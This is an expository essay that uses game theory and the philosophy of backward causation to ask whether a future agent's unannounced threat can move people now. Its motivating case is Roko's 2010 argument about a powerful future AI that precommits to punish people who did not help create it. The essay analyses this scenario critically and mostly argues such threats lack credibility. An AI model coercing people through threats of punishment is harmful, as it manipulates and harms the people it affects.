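# Can a threat from a future agent influence what people do now?

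## The question and a simple game that states it

People often act today to avoid a future harm. A shop keeps its prices up because a rival has said he will otherwise start a price war. An employer raises wages by a few cents an hour because the union has said it will otherwise strike. In both cases the party making the threat already exists, has stated the threat, and will be around to carry it out. The question here is whether a threat can still work when some of these conditions are missing. Can someone who will hold power only later make people act differently now, because of what he would do to them once he has it? This is a question for decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, and for game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. The *target* is the person whose present choice is at stake, and the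 *threatener* is the agent who can punish her only after she has chosen.

How strange the question looks depends on how much of the threatener is in place when the target makes up her mind.

Sometimes the future agent already exists and can speak. Suppose a politician who expects to win next year's election tells the officials of a ministry that he will dismiss anyone who signs a certain contract before he takes office. He has no power over them yet, but they can listen to him, look up how he treated people the last time he made such a threat, and ask whether he has somehow committed himself to carrying it out. It is easy to understand why they might hesitate to sign.

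An institution that people will set up later is a slightly more remote case. Suppose the opponents of a dictatorship say that after its fall they will found a court to try the regime's officials. The court has no judges or building yet, but living people can already discuss it, draft its statute and settle what its judges will have reason to do. An official who worries about his future can at least read what they have written.

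A future agent does not exist yet and has said nothing, so the target has to work out the whole threat herself: that there will be such an agent, what he would count as compliance, and that he would punish her for falling short. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), held that a threat and the commitment behind it both have to reach the person threatened; a kidnapper who cannot get word to the relatives can expect no ransom. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, adds that a threat demanding some positive action needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put the action off forever. An agent who has never spoken has stated neither a demand nor a deadline, so the target would have to infer both.

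### Roko's argument

The dispute over such an agent became known through a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a community blog for discussing artificial intelligence and decision theory. The post, by a user called Roko, based its argument on two agents who exist at different times. The site's summary calls the earlier agent Alice and the later one Bob. Before Bob exists, Alice knows exactly what program he will run on. That program will produce things she likes if she left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If she is also certain that Bob will exist, knowing what he would do seems to be enough to make her pay, even though he has never communicated with her.

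Roko applied this to a future AI system that would be more powerful than anything else in the world and would benevolently act on humanity's own considered values. It would want people to create it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. He thought that people who had considered this argument would be at special risk, because they would be more likely to succeed in simulating the system's program in their heads, as Alice does with Bob's. He concluded that nobody should ever build an AI of that kind. Later retellings often turn the argument into an appeal for donations, which is nearly the opposite of what he intended.

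Most commenters on LessWrong rejected it. They objected that an agent who already exists has no real reason to spend resources punishing people for past decisions, because the punishment does nothing to further his plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, opened his own answer in 2014 with the same objection.

The argument depends on Alice knowing how Bob works, being sure he will exist, and expecting him to punish her if she refuses. It depends very little on Bob being a machine. The game below assumes that Alice knows how Bob works and, at first, that she is certain he will exist, but it leaves open what he will do.

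### The game

Alice chooses first. She can comply with what Bob would want, which lowers her payoff by *c* = 2 and raises his by *b* = 5, or she can refuse. If she refuses, Bob can later punish her, which lowers her payoff by *h* = 10 and his own by *k* = 1, or he can do nothing, which leaves both payoffs at 0.

| Alice | Bob, later | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | has nothing to decide | −2 | 5 |
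| refuses | punishes | −10 | −1 |
| refuses | does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each agent wants a result, counting everything the agent cares about. If Bob takes some pleasure in revenge, his −1 already includes that pleasure, and if he enjoyed revenge enough, the number would be positive. Alice most wants to refuse and have Bob let the matter drop, while Bob most wants her to comply. The row in which he punishes her is the worst for both.

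The exact figures are arbitrary, except that the punishment must hurt Alice more than complying does (*h* is larger than *c*) and must also hurt Bob (*k* is above zero). It does not matter that the punishment hurts her ten times as much as it hurts him. Raising *k* from 1 to 50 would make punishing much worse for Bob, but it would not change any number in Alice's column. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had tied threats to the idea that the threatened party must suffer more than the threatener, and Schelling (1980) argued against them in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In an example from Schelling's earlier essay, someone threatens to ram an old car with his new one. He stands to lose more than the other driver does, but the threat may still succeed if the other driver believes it.

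The order of the moves also matters. In Schelling's analysis, a threat fixes how the threatener will react to the other player's move, so it can work only if the other player moves first or the threatener can force her to. Bob moves second because he comes later, but he cannot talk to Alice before she moves.

When Alice chooses, she does not know which of the two lower rows a refusal would lead to. The standard way to handle this is *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, then add up. Let *p* be the probability, as Alice sees it, that Bob would punish a refusal. Refusing is then worth

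*p* × (−10) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −10*p*

to her, and complying is worth −2 whatever *p* may be. If she puts *p* at 0.5, refusing is worth −5 and she does better to comply. If she puts it at 0.1, refusing is worth −1 and she does better to refuse. The two options come out equal at *p* = 0.2, which is *c* divided by *h*. So Bob does not need Alice to be certain of anything. With these numbers, a little more than one chance in five is enough.

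If Alice is unsure whether Bob will ever exist, *p* becomes a product: the probability that he comes to exist and has power over her, times the probability that he would then punish a refusal. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will ever exist. Even if he would then be certain to punish a refusal, *p* would be only 0.1, and she should still refuse. A bigger punishment lowers the break-even probability. At *h* = 1,000 it falls to one in five hundred, which is why versions of the argument with enormous punishments seem to need so little belief in the threat. But *p* may itself depend on *h*. Schelling remarked that a threat is too large only when its size interferes with its credibility, as when the target finds the punishment too awful to be real and ignores it.

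### Threats, warnings and promises

In this game, Bob's *threat* is a plan to punish Alice if she refuses and leave her alone if she complies. For the threat to work, she must believe both parts. If Bob were going to punish her either way, she would get −12 by complying and −10 by refusing, so the punishment would give her no reason to comply. *Follow-through* means that Bob actually punishes Alice after she refuses.

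The cost *k* distinguishes a threat from other announcements. Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Someone may still have good reason to make a threat because, as Schelling writes, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". In the table, likewise, Bob gets his 5 when Alice complies, and he only loses if he punishes her.

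If punishing Alice instead brought Bob a gain of 1, he would punish a refusal for his own benefit, and anyone who told Alice so would only be informing her, which makes the statement a *warning*. Schelling illustrates the difference with a trespasser. A landowner who says he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would have reason to call them anyway, while a landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat. Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, a paper in the philosophy of language, gives an example of a warning without ill will, in which someone sees a friend about to step onto a rope bridge and shouts that it will break. The speaker is giving the friend information about the bridge, whereas someone making a threat is trying to change the relationship between two people.

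The two can overlap. If a person first binds himself to punish and only then tells the other party, on Schelling's account the binding changes his incentives, and the message is in effect a warning. Likewise, if something had settled before Bob's time that he would punish refusals, Alice would learn of it much as the walker learns about the bridge.

The word "threat" may not fit a silent Bob. For Schiller, people threaten by speaking, as a move in a game meant to get the other player to accept that she is now in a different game, where the action she prefers will bring retaliation. In one of the paper's examples, there is one slice of pizza left, and Wedge says that she loves pizza. Biggs, who is rather paranoid, concludes that she will punch him if he takes the slice. He now believes what a threat would have made him believe, but Schiller holds that Wedge has not threatened him. An Alice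 who frightens herself by thinking about Bob is much like Biggs. "Threat" can still refer to Bob's conditional plan, announced or not, as it does in arguments about Roko's post. But nobody has made a threat in Schiller's sense, and if Alice's belief about the plan is mistaken, there may be no plan either.

Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a *promise* as a pledge to provide benefits to one who acts in line with them. Someone who makes a threat loses something by carrying it out if it fails, while someone who makes a promise loses something by keeping it if it succeeds. Bob might, for instance, promise Alice a reward that is worth 3 to her and lowers his own payoff by 3 if she complies. She would end up with 1 and he with 2, and both would prefer that to the 0 they each get when she refuses and he does nothing. But a successful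 threat would leave Bob with the full 5, so if he cares only about his own payoff and Alice would believe him either way, he would rather threaten. Alice has reason to doubt the promise too, because once she has complied, Bob already has his 5 and gains nothing by giving her the reward.

### Two objections

Two objections stand against the claim that Bob can influence Alice, one about causes and one about motives.

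Causes do not run backward in time, so nothing that Bob does later can change what Alice does now.

Once Alice has refused, Bob will be worse off if he punishes her than if he doesn't, so he will not do it, and she should not expect him to.

People easily confuse the objection about motives with the objection about causes, because both start from the fact that Alice's choice is already past when Bob acts. The commenters who answered Roko used that fact to explain why Bob would have no motive to punish. That is different from saying that no influence could reach Alice. Suppose the game changes so that Bob gains 1 from punishing, as in the case of the warning. The objection about motives disappears, since he would now punish a refusal for his own sake. The objection about causes is as strong as before, because the punishment still comes after the choice. The objection about motives also applies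 to threateners who already exist, such as a union that threatens a long and costly strike over a few cents an hour, and nobody thinks that threat involves backward causation.

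## How an expected punishment acts on the present without backward causation

Alice has already chosen by the time Bob can punish anyone. If she refused, he can hurt her for it, but the punishment comes too late to affect her choice. The objection looks even stronger when the threat works, because Alice complies and Bob never punishes her. Anyone who holds that the punishment itself influenced her then seems to be saying that an event that never happened caused an earlier one.

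That is all correct, but a threat can work without the punishment causing anything.

### From evidence to choice

Alice complies because she already believes that Bob would punish a refusal. She formed that belief from evidence about him, and Bob responds only after she has chosen, so every cause comes before its effect. Her belief is about a later punishment, but that does not make the punishment a cause of the belief. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella to work because she expects rain is acting on a forecast made from earlier measurements, and she takes it even if the rain never comes.

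In *Backward Causation*, a chapter in a handbook on anticipation, Faye (2017) holds that all foresight works this way. An organism learns regularities from the past and uses them to form expectations about the future. Humans do this better than other animals because they know some of the laws of nature, but their information still comes entirely from the past. Faye adds that if people could receive reliable information from the future, their anticipation might be less faulty, or they might never have developed the ability to anticipate at all. Alice's anticipation can be faulty too, since she can dread a punishment that never comes.

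Alice can have evidence about Bob even if he does not exist yet. She may already have the design of the program he will run on. Without a design or anything like it, she can only guess from her own reading and imagination.

Two changes to the game show that Alice's choice depends on what she believes Bob would do, whether or not she is right. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Bob would punish a refusal, but Bob, unknown to her, would not. She still complies. Now suppose that Bob would certainly punish her, but she has hardly thought about him and puts the chance at one in twenty. She refuses, and both of them end up in the worst row of the table.

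| Alice's estimate *p* | What Bob would do after a refusal | Alice's choice | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | punish | complies | −2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | nothing | complies | −2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | punish | refuses | −10 | −1 |
| 0.05 | nothing | refuses | 0 | 0 |

Her choice changes when her estimate changes, but not when only Bob's conduct does. In practice, the estimate and the conduct tend to match, because a politician who dismisses people gets a reputation for it. That connection also runs forward in time, since his past conduct shapes what people now expect of him.

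### When Alice should comply

The break-even figure of 0.2 is one case of a general rule. Alice should comply when her expected loss from refusing is greater than the cost of complying, which is to say when

*p* × *h* > *c*.

The rule does not include Bob's gain *b*, his cost *k*, or anything he eventually does. His cost matters to Alice only as evidence, because it gives her some reason to doubt that he would punish her for no return. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, uses a game with the same structure, in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg thought that threats usually have a built-in implausibility, because carrying them out would be costly or even irrational, and that the threatener's problem is to make his threat plausible enough to the victim. The estimates in such a game are subjective,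 and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art. Likewise, *p* is Alice's own subjective estimate. Bob may be quite certain that he would punish her, but his certainty does not help him unless something raises her estimate.

The rule also depends on Alice being safe once she complies. If she thinks there is some probability *q* that Bob would hurt her even then, complying is worth −*c* − *q* × *h*, and she should comply only if (*p* − *q*) × *h* is greater than *c*. Suppose she puts *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.4. Complying is then worth −6 and refusing −5, so she should refuse, even though *p* is far above 0.2. Bob's threat may therefore be less effective if everyone thinks he is cruel enough to hurt people who comply than if he punishes only those who refuse.

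### What real backward causation would require

Some philosophers think an effect could come before its cause, which raises the question of whether Bob's punishment could be a case of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001, revised October 2025), philosophers paid the idea little attention before the mid-1950s. David Hume's definition of a cause as the earlier of two events had ruled it out. In 1954 Michael Dummett defended the idea in a debate with Antony Flew, who argued that it involved contradictions in terms.

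*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) quotes a 1954 paper in which Dummett granted that causation proper runs forward, because a cause starts a process and its remote effects are later stages of that process. But he thought a later event could sometimes explain an earlier one, and he called such explanations "quasi-causal." In his example, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett held that it would then be rational for the man to keep saying "Click!" so that nobody would have sent him a bill the day before.

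Thirty years later, in a review of D. M. Armstrong and Norman Malcolm's *Consciousness and Causality*, Flew still maintained that Dummett had confused two meanings of "sufficient condition". People may call one event sufficient for another because the first never in fact occurs without the second, or because the first makes the second happen. The first meaning, which is weaker, has no direction in time.

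The weaker meaning of "sufficient condition" is awkward for anyone who wants to explain Alice's compliance by Bob's punishment. Bob punishes only after Alice refuses, so in this weaker sense his punishing is a sufficient condition for her having refused. The man with the envelopes says "Click!" because saying it goes together with the outcome he wants, but Bob's punishing goes together with the refusal he wanted to avoid.

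The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes influencing the past from changing it. An ordinary cause helps to make the future what it will be, without changing it from what it was going to be. In the same way, a backward cause would have helped to make Alice comply in the first place, rather than turning her refusal into compliance. So although people often say that Bob cannot influence Alice because nobody can change the past, that conclusion does not follow.

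*Bringing About the Past* (Dummett 1964) illustrates this with a prayer. A father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son was among them. He hopes that God, who knew at the time that he would pray, saved his son then. He is not asking God to undo a drowning. Dummett notes that people could have a similar reason for trying to affect the past if other people had foreknowledge. Someone could act in order that another person "should have known that I was going to do it" and acted on that knowledge.

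This is very close to what Bob would need, since he would be punishing Alice so that she would have known beforehand that he was going to. Dummett did not pursue the possibility, and Alice does not have that kind of foreknowledge anyway. On Dummett's account, people know about the future either by predicting it from causal laws or by intending to do something themselves. Alice is predicting what Bob will do, and she would make the same prediction from the same evidence even if he later did something else.

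Successful threats are also a difficulty for backward causation, because the punishment never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that backward causation requires *eternalism*, the view that past, present and future events are equally real, since something that does not exist in the future cannot cause anything now. But if Alice complies, there is no punishment at any date, even if eternalism is true. An eternalist could say that Bob's later readiness to punish caused her to comply, but would then have to explain what that readiness contributed beyond the evidence Alice already had.

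### Bilking Bob

The argument that opened this section, that the punishment is either unnecessary or too late, is weaker than it looks as a general argument against affecting the past. Dummett compared arguments of this form with one that was popular in London during the bombing, which held that going to the shelter is pointless because precautions will fail if a bomb is going to kill you and are unnecessary if it isn't. This is a mistake because going to the shelter may be what saves you. Dummett thought the same reasoning about the past contains the same mistake, unless something else separates the two cases.

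Bob can find out what Alice did before he decides whether to punish her, whereas the woman running to the shelter has to decide whether to run before she can find out whether she will survive.

In 1956, Max Black used this kind of opportunity to argue against backward causation. In his example, Houdini announces how a coin will land a minute before someone tosses it, and he is always right. Suppose that the toss causes the announcement. Once Houdini has spoken, someone could decide not to toss the coin, or could learn to make it land the other way. The announcement would then have occurred without its supposed cause. If the tosser kept trying and failing to do this, Black concluded, the announcement must be influencing the toss, which would be very strange but still causation in the usual direction. Philosophers call this the *bilking argument*. Garrett (2022) notes in *Max Black and Backwards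 Causation* that Black's article does not use the word "bilking", which Flew had introduced two years earlier.

Suppose someone claims that Bob's punishing people, or his being ready to, causes their earlier compliance. Bob is well placed to bilk this claim, because he can wait until he sees what Alice has done. If she has complied, he can abandon the plan, and she will still have complied. If she has refused, he can punish her, and the supposed cause will occur without its effect. If he found that his arm would not move whenever Alice had refused, the natural conclusion would be that her refusal was affecting him.

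Dummett's own test case is useful here. A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt, with two days for the journey out, two for the hunt and two for the return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunting is over. He points out that an earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. He stops once the party is home, because then he knows how they behaved. Dummett proposes that someone challenge him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If he accepts the challenge and keeps accepting it, he will sooner or later have to give up one of three beliefs:

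- that his dancing goes together with earlier bravery;
- that he can dance whenever he chooses;
- that he can find out how the hunt went independently of whether he intends to dance.

Most people would give up one of the first two beliefs. A stubborn chief could instead give up the last, and begin to distrust the observers whenever he meant to dance. Dummett saw no argument that would force the chief to abandon that position.

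Bob cannot escape in the same way. He would have to reason that, since he is about to punish Alice for refusing, she has probably complied. But if she has complied, he has no refusal to punish. He must give up the belief that punishing goes together with earlier compliance, which the rules of the game already contradict.

Philosophers disagree about whether the chief's dancing makes sense only if he doesn't know the outcome. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, argues that critics have wrongly attributed this requirement to Dummett. Bob knows that Alice refused, so he fails this requirement. Even without it, he still faces the conflict among the three beliefs.

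Black tried to show that backward causation is impossible anywhere, but it is doubtful that he succeeded. Garrett replies that if someone could prevent the toss but never does, the announcements still match the tosses. If someone does prevent it, the act of prevention may itself have caused the earlier announcement, much as a backup switch may light a lamp when the main switch is off. Garrett admits that referees found such causation unfamiliar and "wildly disjunctive", but he sees nothing impossible in it. Garrett (2024), in *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction*, again argues that Black failed. Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, describes a world divided by a wall, with causal processes running in opposite directions on the two sides. If sceptics from both sides cross over to bilk, they cannot both succeed, and Roache sees no reason why only one of them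 should. By contrast, Ben-Yami (2007), in *The impossibility of backwards causation*, draws on discussions of special relativity to argue that Dummett's conditions actually count against backward causation by agents.

Bob gains nothing even if Black's critics are right. Roache's case needs two sets of processes running in opposite directions, but in the game Alice and Bob live in the same ordinary sequence of events. Garrett's proposal would give Alice's compliance a later cause whatever Bob did, either his staying ready to punish or his giving up the plan. Bob would get his 5 either way, so keeping the threat would have no advantage over dropping it.

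### Reasoning as if a choice had past effects

Some people who discuss decision theory make the more modest claim that when others can predict an agent's choice, he may reason *as if* it affected the past, because people have already responded to a prediction of it. Bob might think that if he were the kind of agent who leaves refusals unpunished, Alice would have foreseen that too.

The natural explanation is that Alice's prediction and Bob's later act both result from an earlier state of Bob, namely his program, or his character if he is a person. The two match because they share a source, just as two newspapers may carry the same story when both took it from one agency. This explains how threats can work without any backward influence.

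A common cause can also make an apparently useful action pointless. Price and Liu discuss the example of a gene that disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Someone who quits smoking to lower her chance of cancer loses the pleasure of smoking without changing whether she has the gene. Likewise, if Bob could depart from his program at the last moment, doing so would not change what Alice had already concluded from reading it.

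Defenders of the idea can answer that this describes Bob from the outside. When he is deciding, he cannot look up what his program makes him do, because his deciding is part of how the program runs. And if the program settles everything, he cannot depart from it at the last minute. Price and Liu make a related point by charging the man tuppence each time he says "Click!", which makes his case a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted the choice. If people who pay the tuppence regularly end up better off, then anyone who calls the payment irrational because causes only run forward has to explain why that rule about causes should govern what people do. Dummett himself, in a later discussion that they quote, did not much care whether anyone used the word "cause" and asked instead, "Is there any sense in doing this thing?"

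A common cause explains what moved Alice, who acted on what she knew about Bob's program, but it does not answer that question for Bob. He is also in a worse position than the man with the envelopes, who says "Click!" while the envelope is still sealed. When Bob decides whether to punish, he has in effect already opened the envelope and found the bill.

Alice can act now on what she expects Bob to do, so the objection about causes does not rule out influence by anticipation. It does refute the claim that carrying out the punishment brings about her earlier compliance. Once she has refused, punishing her would leave Bob 1 worse off and could not get him the 5 he wanted, and the causal account does not explain why he would go ahead.

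## Why a punishment that no longer pays is hard to believe in

Before she chooses, Alice can work out what Bob will do if she refuses. He will have already lost the 5 he hoped for. Punishing her would leave him with −1, while letting the matter drop would leave him with 0, so he will let it drop. Alice will therefore get 0 if she refuses and −2 if she complies, so she refuses.

Game theorists call this method *backward induction*. They settle the last choice first, then use the result to settle the choice before it. Here the method gives Alice a *p* of zero. A harsher punishment doesn't help Bob, because zero times *h* is zero for any *h*.

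### Two equilibria

The threat may still seem to work if everyone expects Alice to comply and expects Bob to punish her if she doesn't. Given Bob's plan, Alice does best to comply. If she complies, Bob never has to punish her, so he loses nothing by planning to. Neither could do better by changing plans alone.

That makes the pair of plans a *Nash equilibrium*. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines this as a prediction of each player's strategy in which every player maximizes their own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. A strategy is a complete plan that also covers situations that may never arise, so Bob has one even if Alice complies. The table gives Alice's result first in each cell.

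| | Bob would punish a refusal | Bob would do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice complies | −2, 5 | −2, 5 |
| Alice refuses | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody leaves anything to chance. In one, Alice complies and Bob would have punished a refusal. In the other, Alice refuses and Bob does nothing. (If Bob may randomize, Alice's compliance is also part of an equilibrium whenever he would punish with a probability of at least 0.2.)

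The equilibrium with the threat depends on a tie. If Alice complies, Bob gets 5 whether he planned to punish refusal or do nothing. A small chance of error breaks the tie. If Alice means to comply but refuses by mistake one time in a hundred, planning to punish gives Bob an average of 4.94, while planning to do nothing gives him 4.95.

The table also leaves out the order of the moves. According to Myerson, John von Neumann had argued in 1928 that any game can be reduced to a table like this one, in which players choose complete plans simultaneously. Schelling's examples in 1960 often depended on who moved when and who could commit himself. The German economist Reinhard Selten wrote in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about commitment, which the prevailing theory of cooperative games had assumed away. In 1965 Selten published a stricter test for equilibria.

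The test uses *subgames*. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward, treated as a game in its own right. After Alice refuses, the remaining subgame consists of a single choice by Bob. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that remain best replies in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Bob's plan to punish fails the test because, in that subgame, punishing gives him −1 and doing nothing gives him 0. In the only equilibrium that passes, Alice refuses and Bob does nothing.

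Selten (1975) wrote in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that he had wanted to rule out equilibria that prescribe "disequilibrium behavior" in subgames nobody reaches. By then he thought his earlier test had not removed every difficulty of this kind, so he renamed it "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter test. The earlier test is enough to rule out Bob's threat.

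Schelling had already made this point informally. In his example, a man tells his companion to shut the window or he will set off an explosion that kills them both. She has no reason to believe him unless he has arranged things so that he can't back out. One of Schelling's tables has the same structure as the running game. If the first player goes ahead, the second chooses between getting 1 and getting 0. The second will take the 1, which gives the first player 2. The second could threaten to take the 0, which would leave the first player with nothing. The first player would back off and settle for 1 only if he believed that the second would have to carry out this threat.

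### The credibility condition

Bob will carry out the punishment only if, after a refusal, punishing is worth more to him than doing nothing. In the running game this would require −*k* > 0, which is impossible because *k* is above zero. The table may leave something out, though, such as an advantage in his dealings with other people later on. If *g* stands for any further gain of that kind, his threat is credible when

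*g* > *k*.

Bob's gain from compliance, *b*, does not appear in the condition because once Alice has refused, he has lost it whether he punishes her or not. Even if her compliance had been worth five million to him instead of 5, he would still be choosing between −1 and 0. An enormous stake in what people do now would therefore give an agent a reason to threaten them, but no reason to carry out the threat after they refused.

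In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Zagare distinguishes two properties of a threat. A threat is *capable* if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than if they had complied, and *credible* if carrying it out would be rational. Bob's threat is capable, since −10 is worse for Alice than −2, but it is not credible.

The condition gives a definite answer only if Alice knows Bob's payoffs, and a real Alice would be unsure of them. Rosenthal argued in 1980 that players in games of this type should assign a subjective probability to every later choice and reason backward from those probabilities. Alice's *p* is then her probability that Bob's *g* is greater than his *k*, perhaps because he has dealings she doesn't know about. She may also have misjudged *k*, for instance if Bob enjoys revenge more than she thinks.

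The threat of a severe enough punishment can be worth heeding even if the punishment is very unlikely, so the argument from Bob's motives is not by itself enough reason for an uncertain person to ignore every threat. To believe a threat, she would need evidence that Bob would still have a reason to punish after she had refused.

The answer also assumes that nothing Bob or anyone else did earlier forces his choice, and that the two of them play only once. The first assumption doesn't hold when there is a commitment device, and the second doesn't hold in Selten's chain-store game, in which a firm faces one potential competitor after another.

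### Governments have the same problem

Bob would have this difficulty even if he weren't a bully. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the same difficulty in a government that wants only what is best for society.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses are standing, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. If everyone knew the government would never build the levees, people would live elsewhere. But people can see that the government will want to protect any houses that are there. Unless a law forbids building on the plain, they build there, and the army engineers then build the levees.

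To compare the government with Bob, suppose that living by the river is worth 2 to the families, that floods would do 10 worth of damage to unprotected houses, and that levees would cost the public 6. Once the houses are there, society ends up with −4 if the government builds the levees (2 minus 6) and −8 if it doesn't (2 minus 10), so the government builds them. The families foresee this and move in, gaining 2 while other people pay the 6. If they had been sure that the government wouldn't build levees, they would have expected to lose 8 by moving, so they would have stayed away and society would have ended up with 0.

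So refusing protection is the government's best policy until the houses are built, when it becomes the worst. Like Bob's punishment, the refusal would have worked by being expected, and it hurts whoever has to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, at each date, it is the best one given what people have already done and given that later policies will be selected in the same way. Building the levees is consistent in this sense, although it leads to a worse result than a firm refusal would. They show why with a model of two periods. In its simplest form, let *x* be what people do first, π what the government does later, and *S* how well society fares. People act on what they expect, so *x* depends on π. A government choosing its policy in advance would look for the point where

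∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/dπ) = 0.

After people have acted, *x* is fixed, and the government looks for the point where

∂*S*/∂π = 0.

The effect of the later policy on the earlier behavior has dropped out. The two calculations agree only if the policy has no such effect, or if the effect makes no difference to society. In Bob's case, the 5 he would have got from Alice's compliance drops out.

A government that acts this way takes the whole future into account, but Kydland and Prescott write that no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions. In a later paper, they point out that a government that recalculates its best tax plan after the first period, taking past decisions as given, will depart from its original plan even without any uncertainty. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*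 that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a greedy ruler or conflict among citizens.

The problem also affects promises. A government may offer patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it. Kydland and Prescott expected few readers to favor cancelling patents on those grounds. In their inflation example, a government that does what seems best at each date ends up with more inflation than if it had kept prices stable, and with no less unemployment. The background paper to their Nobel Prize (2004) treats the problem as fundamental for many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy. The problem is closely related to Selten's work. The *Award ceremony speech* for his Nobel Prize credited him with excluding "empty threats and promises", and mentioned dealings between private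 agents and a government among the uses of his work.

### Why a future agent is the hardest case

The government could pass a law against building on the flood plain, which would affect people when they decide whether to build. Bob has no power over Alice when she chooses. He is also in a weaker position than most people who make threats.

A union whose employer refuses a raise can strike until he gives in. A late raise is still worth having, so the strike may be worthwhile. Bob, however, wanted Alice to do something before a date that has now passed, so hurting her cannot get him the help she didn't give.

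A threat that is not credible can still work if the other side has a choice left to make, as one of Zagare's games shows. A challenger decides whether to demand something from a defender. The defender can concede or resist, and if he resists, the challenger can back down or fight. Fighting is the worst result for both, so the defender's threat to fight is not credible. But he can safely resist because he knows that the challenger will then back down. The challenger foresees this and never makes the demand. Alice, however, has no choice left after Bob's, so he cannot count on her to back down.

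Bob has also made no announcement. Someone who makes a threat publicly may look weak if he doesn't carry it out, but Bob would not be going back on anything he had said. Schelling advised people who fear a threat to do what it would forbid before the other side makes it, since there is then "neither incentive nor commitment for retaliation." Anyone who refuses an agent that does not exist yet follows this advice automatically. Schelling also warned that a threat loses force if its limits are vague, because both sides will want to find a way out of it when the time comes. If Alice had to guess what Bob wanted, he can easily decide that she did enough. In Roko's argument, for instance, donors give all their disposable income, but people can disagree about how much of an income is disposable.

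Finally, Bob may never meet Alice again. Schelling thought that a person can stake his reputation on a threat only if the present dispute has some continuity with later ones. The politician who dismisses an official for signing a contract still has a ministry to run, and the remaining officials will notice the dismissal. If everyone Bob wanted to influence has already chosen, nobody is left to learn from the punishment.

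### Being believed is worth more than punishing

Bob does best if Alice believes he would punish her and complies. He then gets 5, whether or not he would really have punished her. If she doesn't believe him and refuses, he gets −1 by punishing her and 0 by leaving her alone. So whatever she believes, being truly ready to punish never leaves him better off, and it leaves him worse off if she refuses.

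Schelling noted that the more certain a threatener is to punish a refusal, the less likely he is to have to. This gives Bob a strong interest in appearing certain to punish. But a Bob who would never punish anyone has the same interest, and Alice knows it, so appearing certain should influence her very little unless a harmless Bob could not easily fake it. If Bob doesn't exist yet, she can't even observe how certain he appears.

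Bob would benefit if Alice had good reason to expect the punishment, but that doesn't mean he would carry it out. People sometimes argue that it does, because she can have good reason to expect the punishment only if he really would punish her. The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. A man might benefit if his bank had good reason to think he was rich, and perhaps it could have good reason only if he were rich, but that doesn't make him rich. Bob would be glad to have been the kind of agent who punishes, but this gives him no reason to punish Alice after she has refused, unless his choice and her prediction are connected in some way that the game leaves out.

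### Doubts about backward induction

Backward induction assumes that players will keep reasoning the same way whatever has happened so far. Binmore, a game theorist, questioned this in 1987. If a player makes a move that the solution rules out for a rational player, it is not clear why anyone should still rely on the solution to predict his next move.

This could matter if Alice faces the same choice twice and Bob can punish her after each refusal. In the second round he would do nothing, for the usual reason, so she will refuse. Punishing her in the first round therefore gains him nothing, and he does nothing then either. But if he punishes her first refusal anyway, Alice learns that she was wrong about the first round, and she had used the same reasoning to conclude that she was safe in the second. She may well put *p* above 0.2 now and comply. Bob would then finish with 4 (a loss of 1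 and a gain of 5) instead of the 0 that the solution would have given him, so the punishment may have been quite shrewd even though it looked irrational.

Game theorists disagree about what follows. Aumann proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) that play will reach the backward-induction outcome if the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that all are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Binmore considers it generally accepted that rational players need not stick to the solution once someone has departed from it. Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) had already pointed to paradoxes that the usual assumption of common knowledge creates. Reny argued in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible play of the game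 he examined. Dekel and Gul report in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction. These results need not contradict Aumann's theorem, which applies if the players have common knowledge of rationality. Much of the criticism concerns what players should believe after a move that such knowledge would have ruled out.

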